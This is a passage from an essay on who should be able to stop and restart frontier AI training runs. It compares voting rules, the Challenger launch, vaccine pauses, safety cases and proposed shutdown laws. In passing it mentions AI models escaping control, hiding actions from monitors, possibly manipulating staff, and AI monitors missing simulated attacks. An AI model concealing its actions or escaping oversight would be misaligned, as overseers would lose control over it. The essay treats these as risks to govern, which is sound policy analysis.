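| Four of five | Each follows her own reading | 53% | 3.1% |

When reviewers vote strategically, a unanimity rule lets through ten times as many dangerous runs as it would if they all voted according to their own readings. That is nearly as many as the four-of-five rule lets through, and unanimity also holds up far more harmless runs. Under the four-of-five rule, a reviewer has no reason to vote against her own reading, because her vote matters only when one colleague has already refused. If a needless delay costs $50 million and a dangerous restart costs $5 billion, the average loss per alarm is $27 million under the four-of-five rule and $38 million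 under unanimity with strategic voting.

Requiring more people to approve a restart doesn't help. If 20 equally skilled reviewers all had to approve, the share of dangerous runs that resume would rise from 2.5% to 3.1%, and the share of harmless runs that resume would fall to 24%.

Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey (2000) tested the theory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*. They used two jars, one with seven red balls and three blue, and the other with the colours reversed. Each participant privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, and groups of three or six voted on which jar it was. Under the unanimity rule, the group's answer was "red" only if everyone voted red.

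Participants who had seen a blue ball voted red 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% of the time in groups of six, while the theory predicted 31% and 65%. People therefore voted against their own evidence more often in larger groups, but the increase was smaller than predicted. As a result, the larger groups wrongly answered "red" less often than the smaller ones, the opposite of what the theory predicted. The experiment supports the worry that giving everyone a veto weakens scrutiny, but not the stronger claim that adding signers makes a dangerous restart more likely.

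The theory also assumes that reviewers vote once, without talking. In some rounds of the experiment, groups held a straw vote first. Most participants reported their ball honestly and then voted for whatever the straw vote suggested. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) argued that unanimity works well when jurors with similar aims can share information or when a split jury leads to a new trial. Both conditions could hold at a company, where reviewers can share what they know and a refusal only keeps the run stopped until the next meeting. Written estimates before the discussion could serve as the straw vote.

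A company that gives its head of safety a veto over every restart has a reason to appoint someone who will rarely use it. A cautious adviser who has to persuade others could be more useful than a lenient one with a veto.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Freezing weather was forecast, and they feared the boosters' rubber seals would not work in the cold. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch.

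NASA managers attacked the recommendation. One asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch, and none of the engineers who had objected had a vote. Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, refused to sign the approval, so a vice-president in Utah signed it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

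The engineers' evidence was thin. The seals had suffered damage on the coldest flight, but also on a much warmer one. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the presidential commission investigating the disaster that he and his colleagues had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". He considered this the reverse of a normal flight review, in which the people who want to fly must show that flying is safe.

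The burden of proof decided whether Challenger launched. When evidence is thin, requiring engineers to prove danger leads to a launch, while requiring managers to prove safety leads to a delay. The engineers had to be close to 100% certain of danger to stop the launch, even though a failure would kill seven people and waiting for warmer weather would delay the launch by perhaps a few days.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, argues that a veto for the engineers would have prevented the launch. It recommends requiring four groups at OpenAI to each sign off before a risky launch or before development continues past a checkpoint. Each group would also have a "big red button" to halt work in an emergency.

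This may be right about the engineers, who never changed their minds. But the head of engineering was one of the four managers who voted, and he gave way under pressure. McDonald's refusal to sign did not stop the launch because somebody else could sign in his place. A restart rule that relies on signatures should name each signer and forbid substitutes after a refusal. It should also require the people who want to resume to prove that it is safe, or the signers may be asked to prove that it is unsafe, as Boisjoly was.

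### One illness and two restart dates

A restart rule can also fail by keeping harmless work stopped for too long. In September 2020, AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford were testing a COVID-19 vaccine in several countries. A British volunteer developed symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, and the company paused its trials worldwide on 6 September.

An independent committee and the British regulator reviewed the case, and the British trial resumed on 12 September, after six days. In response to the same event, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed the trials' safety data and asked about similar vaccines from the same researchers. It let the American trial resume on 23 October, after almost seven weeks, 41 days later than the British trial.

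The delay mattered because several European countries at first withheld the vaccine from older people, since few of them had taken part in the earlier trials. The American trial supplied much of the missing evidence in March 2021. With a faster restart, it might have done so weeks earlier, depending on how quickly volunteers enrolled. The delay mattered less to Americans, because their regulator had authorised three other vaccines by then and never authorised this one.

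The extra weeks of review were unlikely to reveal the vaccine's most serious known danger, a rare and sometimes fatal combination of blood clots and low platelets. Doctors noticed it only in 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccine, and a trial with 30,000 volunteers was probably too small to show it. The British reviewers also allowed a restart without proving what had caused the volunteer's illness. Under the standard for restarting a nuclear reactor, the trial might have waited much longer.

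On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six women, out of about 6.8 million people vaccinated, developed the same type of clot. During the pause, doctors reported more cases, which brought the confirmed total to 15, and learned that heparin, a common treatment for clots, could make this kind worse. So the pause could save lives even if the vaccine returned unchanged.

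On 23 April an advisory committee of outside experts voted ten to four, with one abstention, to resume use of the vaccine. The agencies lifted the pause that day and added a warning. Some of the four who voted no wanted a stronger warning for younger women. Under a unanimity rule, their disagreement about the conditions would have kept the vaccine on hold for everyone, unless the others had accepted their wording.

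The ten-day pause may have reduced confidence in the vaccine. The number of Americans getting vaccinated each day began to fall at about the same time, but most of the people eager to be vaccinated had already had a dose, so the pause can't be the only cause.

### What the people who restart should need

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from late September 2026, makes a safety case the main requirement. It calls for this structured documentation before the company starts or continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run, so a paused run needs a safety case too. An alarm may show that the argument for the run was wrong, so reusing the old document would not be enough to justify restarting.

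Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, describes further checks that go with the senior leaders' review:

- A member of another team writes a dissent report, which looks for flaws and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.
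- If somebody finds a problem that could undermine the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every run that relies on it.

The dissent report addresses the bias of people who want their run back better than another signature would, because someone who has to write down a document's flaws must read it, while a signer can skim it. But giving each leader a veto creates a unanimity rule, which has the weakness Feddersen and Pesendorfer identified unless the leaders share their readings before they vote.

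The guidelines also recommend that, after a serious incident, investigators run experiments that change or remove parts of the training to find out which part caused the misbehaviour. IT之家 adds that a company should be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for example to create training data or grade other models. Otherwise it could fix the paused run and leave the same fault in the next one.

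Safety cases have limits. thezvi welcomes the guidelines but worries that they list risks one by one, and doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Any list leaves out the dangers that nobody thought of. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats "safe enough" as meaning that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what is acceptable. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that US nuclear designs must keep the expected frequency of a large core meltdown below one in 10,000 years, and wants a similar limit for AI. She also thinks that complete safety cases for much more advanced models may be impossible with current knowledge, and accepts that work would stay paused if nobody could meet a strict standard.

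An independent panel can judge the safety case without a stake in the run. The closest existing model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for staff who disagree with a technical decision. As Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, review the dispute. The employee can appeal if the panel rejects the concern. She likes that a stand-in can present the objection so that the employee stays anonymous.

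Outside experts were already working inside OpenAI by the end of 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments will complement its safety cases. Apollo planned to have six people inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including whether training had rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

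This work could improve the evidence for a restart, but the assessors advise and publish, and the agreements, as thezvi describes them, don't give them a vote. Four months is also far too long to wait after an ordinary alarm, so a company would need a few independent reviewers on call, with access arranged in advance.

The remaining option is to set the conditions for restarting in advance, while nobody is under pressure to meet a launch date. For the night-duty engineer's run, the rule might be that training resumes once somebody has identified which program sent the messages and a sealed copy of the run no longer sends them. Any competent engineer could check this, so the restart wouldn't need a committee.

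Less familiar dangers are harder to describe in advance. When OpenAI held back its largest run in August 2026, its condition for proceeding was "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This condition specified the kind of evidence but not the amount. Later that year, OpenAI proposed requiring companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a fixed level of capability.

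InfoCom reports that OpenAI favours measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. For the first level, OpenAI suggested that the criteria focus on how well people can monitor a model, which is closer to what people need to know when deciding whether to restart.

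*Coordinated Pausing* concludes that whoever decides on a restart will probably need some discretion, because the understanding and safeguards required depend on the case. It also repeats advice that developers should plan other uses for computers left idle by a pause and avoid promising release dates. A company that does both has less to gain from a hasty restart.

### A pause that grows only with support

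Hastings-Woodhouse combines several of these methods in a plan for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Any staff member could halt a training run immediately. A single point of contact, a role that would rotate among senior staff, would carry out the order. This person would not interact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

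The person who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval. To resume training, the technical team would have to present a safety case, and the board would have to approve it by a supermajority. A simple majority might be enough for lower-risk decisions that the board could reverse.

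To guard against sabotage, she considers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause. She prefers the immediate halt as more cautious, because nobody can rule out a danger that grows within hours or minutes. Requiring senior approval after the first hour would limit what a saboteur could achieve.

Such a plan needs a default for a divided board. If five of nine members want to restart, they have a majority but may not have a supermajority. The run should stay stopped if the decision depends on the safety case, but it should restart if each extension of the stop needs fresh approval. A company that adopts both rules has to specify which one takes precedence.

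The 20-person example shows how much the default matters. Suppose one person can stop a run for 24 hours, and three must agree to extend the stop. The comparison rests on these assumptions:

- As before, one run in 100 is dangerous, each person misreads 5% of harmless runs, and three people each have an even chance of noticing the danger.
- The person who stops a run shows her evidence to two colleagues who understand the system, and they judge it separately. Each agrees with her about 80% of real dangers and 20% of false alarms. The three must all agree to extend the stop.
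- An extended stop lasts two weeks in total, which is long enough to deal with any danger. One day achieves nothing by itself.

| Rule | Days lost on harmless runs | Chance of missing the danger |
|---|---|---|
| One person can stop a run for two weeks | 889 | 12.5% |
| Three people must agree before any stop, which lasts two weeks | 105 | 87.5% |
| One person can stop a run for a day; three must agree to extend | 97 | 44% |
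| One person can stop a run for a day; both colleagues must clear it to restart | 361 | 16% |

The two-stage rule loses about a ninth as many days as the one-person rule, but it misses the danger more than three times as often. Most of those misses happen when one of the two colleagues isn't convinced on the first day and the run restarts. The two-stage rule loses slightly fewer days than requiring three people before any stop, and it misses the danger half as often.

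The last row reverses the default, so the run stays stopped unless both colleagues clear it. This takes almost four times as many days as the extension rule but catches most of the dangers that the extension rule misses. With the earlier figures of $50 million for a two-week stop and $5 billion of harm averted, the extension rule saves $2.4 billion on average over the 100 runs, and the clearance rule saves $2.9 billion. The two one-stage rules save $1.2 billion and $0.2 billion.

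The ranking depends on what investigators can do in a day. If they can always find and remove the danger within a day of a stop, the extension rule saves $4 billion and the clearance rule saves $3 billion, because the longer stops add only delay. A company should therefore favour the extension rule for problems it can usually diagnose overnight, such as a strange log message, and the clearance rule for a suspected escape.

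Both rules depend on the two colleagues replying, so the 24 hours should end only after both have answered. The colleagues should decide whether anyone has explained the alarm well enough to put the chance of danger below the company's threshold. If the engineer had to convince them that the run is dangerous, she would be in Boisjoly's position.

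## Should people outside the company be able to order a stop?

Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to make a company withdraw an AI model from the European market. The United States has no law written for that purpose, but in June its government used export controls to get Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but they appear able only to report. Outsiders don't lose money when a run stops, which makes them fairer judges of whether it should. But they hear about a danger later than the staff do, so they are badly placed to respond to an emergency such as a model escaping overnight.

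### What officials can order today

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", ask the developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may also ask the developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" at EU level. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so in practice the request works as an order.

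Article 93 contains no test for lifting a stop. The closest provision lets the Commission hold talks with the developer before making a request. If the developer offers suitable safeguards during those talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A developer therefore knows roughly how to avoid a stop, but to get one lifted it would presumably have to persuade the same officials who ordered it.

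A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk, but it can't order anything itself. The Commission's power also concerns the European market, so it is much better suited to stopping a launch there than a training run in California on a model not yet available in Europe.

To order a stop, American officials have had to use export controls, which were designed for other purposes. These controls govern who may receive a technology, so the June order on Fable 5 targeted only foreign nationals, and American customers lost the model as a side effect. Published accounts of its return include security commitments but no standard that Anthropic had to meet, and the two sides seem to have negotiated the terms of the restart as they went.

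State laws rely on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as a compromise that provides transparency rather than regulatory control. The reporting duty covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophe that has already begun. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and let the state seek fines from those that don't. Neither law lets an official order a halt, so neither contains a test for ordering or lifting one.

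### What the White House accord's auditors can do

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

The companies agreed to four layers of control. They will monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will carry out "independent assessments of whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An independent committee of each company's board will receive the reports and make sure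 problems get fixed.

An auditor can therefore tell a company and its board committee that the company's monitors miss half of what they should catch, but can't halt the run while the monitors are being repaired. The committee might insist that work stop until the repair is finished, much as OpenAI's board safety committee can already hold back a release, but the committee's members are directors of the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories have no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can presumably choose an auditor that suits it.

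Federal officials have slightly more access than this, but no more authority. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that lets the government examine frontier models before their release, and one of his executive orders has ruled out mandatory licensing. An official who had concerns about a model could warn the company, but could not block its release under the scheme.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

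The strongest federal proposal is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. Companies would have to remain technically able to stop a model's output, cut off its users and shut it down. The secretary of homeland security could order them to do so after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would carry out the order, as the bill would not give the Department of Homeland Security a switch of its own (Anadolu Agency, *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*).

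The test for ordering a stop is that the secretary "determines that a covered incident has occurred". Four kinds of event count:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
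- It escapes control, for example by pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend or by getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

The bar for severity is low, because three of the four kinds of incident require no damage. An agent that hid one small action from a monitor would qualify, though the secretary's response would have to be proportionate. But the evidence must be strong, because the incident must already have happened. The engineer on night duty estimated a 30% chance that her model had escaped, which would hardly support a finding that it had.

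The bill would not cover most training runs. It would apply to companies that offer a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, the event that prompted the bill, because the break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

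An order has no expiry date, and there is no test for lifting it. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off while it waits. The secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. After that, the company has until 60 days from the order to file with the federal appeals court in Washington. An overworked department could keep a harmless model switched off for weeks by not replying.

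Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. That is a lot for a small developer, but a model that earns $7.3 billion a year brings in that much daily, so the owner of a more successful model might lose less by paying the fine than by switching it off. The secretary could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court, which is probably the stronger threat.

In late November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took their seats on 3 January, after which he would have to introduce it again. His prospects then look better in one respect, with at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But Trump has dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy", and if he vetoed the bill, Lieu would need many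 more Republicans like Moran to reach the 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes needed to override him.

### California's proposed shutdown power

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September doesn't require a kill switch, though it is often described as a kill-switch order. It told officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers keep the ability to shut their models down completely.

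The experts recommended going further than that bill. They would require developers to show that they can shut a model down, and would also let state officials order a shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu report, officials could act on "compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat" or a serious risk that people will lose control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and then investigate what had happened. According to Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, the state could step in only if the developer "cannot or will not contain" the danger.

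Officials would lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. Of the proposals for dangerous models in use, this is the only one that sets a condition for restarting. But if the final law uses similar wording, a company could argue as soon as its model was switched off that the order should end, because a model that is off poses no imminent danger. A better test would be whether the danger would return if the model were switched back on. The state's investigation could determine that, but in UA.News's account the restart doesn't have to wait for it.

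None of this was law by the end of November. Newsom had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office, and lawmakers were due back on 7 December. Congress could also overrule the state. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reporting, but one of its two sponsors was rewriting it in November to keep stricter state laws.

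The tests look like this side by side:

| Measure | Status | Who could order a stop | Test for ordering | Test for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | European Commission | "Where necessary and appropriate" | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Secretary of homeland security | The secretary "determines that a covered incident has occurred" | None; no reply to an appeal counts as refusal |
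| California's recommendations | Governor has drafted legislation | State officials | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or serious risk of losing control | The imminent danger has passed |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | SB 53 in force; RAISE Act from January 2027 | Nobody | None | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nobody outside the company | None | None |

The first three all treat stopping and restarting differently, but none requires wider agreement before a restart. The Kill Switch bill even requires the secretary to consult two other officials before ordering a stop, but its section on appeals doesn't mention them, so she could apparently lift the order alone. Under the bill, a stopped model stays off by default until the secretary or a court acts.

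### Evaluators inside the companies

In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR "employee-like access", which includes hardware, office space and the use of internal tools and systems, Hindustan Times reports. After METR and Redwood Research carried out a trial review at OpenAI, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

Neither arrangement, as the newspaper describes it, lets the evaluators halt anything. The phrase "employee-like" fits here too, because Anthropic has published no right for ordinary employees to stop a run. The evaluators' influence comes from what they find and whom they can tell. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

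That influence is weaker if the company can edit the report or decline to renew the arrangement. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state's experts suggested that officials, instead of the companies, might assign auditors to evaluations. They also want auditors to give state regulators their unredacted findings. An evaluator working inside the company could then see a problem before a regulator would, and the regulator could use legal authority that the evaluator lacks to act on it.

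Letting the evaluators order a stop themselves would be faster. But while they need the company's consent for access, a company that feared expensive stops could invite only evaluators who were unlikely to order one, or invite nobody. The right to order a stop would have to come with a legal duty to give evaluators access. Even then, a short pause that the company or a regulator must review the next day would be easier to defend than an indefinite one, since evaluators know less than the staff about how the systems fit together.

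### Better motives and worse information

Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is easy to build, because a company that shuts a system down loses money and falls behind its rivals. An outside official faces neither loss and can impose the same rule on the rivals, which may be why some insiders would welcome compulsion. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches in September.

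The evidence threshold formula shows how delay can offset a regulator's better motives. In the earlier examples, anyone who counted everybody's losses should stop at a 1% chance of danger, but a company that ignored the harm to others would wait for 10%. Suppose a regulator counts all the harm but needs a week to act, by which time a pause averts only 5% of it instead of half. Its threshold is then also 10%. At a 5% chance of danger, neither would stop the run, although an immediate stop would have been worth $200 million on average.

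When a danger is slow, a regulator has time to act. If a company plans to publish a model's weights next month, refusing next week prevents as much harm as refusing today. The regulator's threshold is still 1% and the company's 10%, so the regulator makes the better decision whenever the risk lies in between. The same applies to restarting a run after a serious incident, when there is time to investigate and the company badly wants to resume. Outsiders are much less useful in the first hour of an emergency, when only the staff and their monitors can act.

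Outsiders also depend on the company for most of what they know. Anthropic tested its AI monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor missed half of them all ten times and caught only eight consistently. A regulator relying on that monitor's reports would have missed the same attacks. Public information can also be out of date. Constantin reports that on 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep the pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. By OpenAI's account, it had resumed training on 1 October, and it had announced this six days before the date on the letter.

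Officials aren't neutral either, and a government could abuse a stop as easily as a rival could. Regulators tend to get more blame for letting a danger through than for causing a delay, which may partly explain why American officials took almost seven weeks to restart a vaccine trial that British ones restarted in six days. Elected politicians have other motives. Newsom is likely to run for president and presents his plan as an answer to Trump. Trump wants faster development and might never use a shutdown power if he had one. In November he and his vice-president pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate a chief executive who had resigned, so a president could plausibly press a company over a launch too.

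The proposals deal with this partly by limiting what an official can do. They require the official to use the least restrictive measure and to report to Congress, and they provide quick access to a court. These limits make a politically motivated stop harder to sustain. None of them delays the order itself, so an honest official still has enough power to act.

### Who would hold the right over the whole industry

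Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House have proposed a law that would itself stop the work. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, their bills would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under the House version, nobody could train or modify the most advanced systems until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. The pause would then end, regardless of what anyone had learned about the models. Congress could make the pause permanent by refusing to fund the department. Both bills were in committee when The Standard described them.

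Other proposals would give the right to order a stop to a regulator or to whoever controls the chips. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the use of catastrophically risky models. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a research institute in Washington, proposed chips that run only with a valid "operating license", so the licensing authority could stop a company's work by withdrawing permission. Mark Nitzberg suggested a stricter version to Hall, in which each chip needs a fresh signal from the authorities every minute. Anyone who could interrupt that signal, including an attacker, could halt every data centre that relied on it.

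Chip licensing would work worldwide only if the countries with access to the chips agreed to build in the mechanism and agreed on who issues the licences. Coordinated pausing among companies raises the same question of authority on a smaller scale, and Alaga and Schuett propose a shared auditor at first and eventually a regulator. No international body yet has the authority to issue the licences or oversee the pauses.
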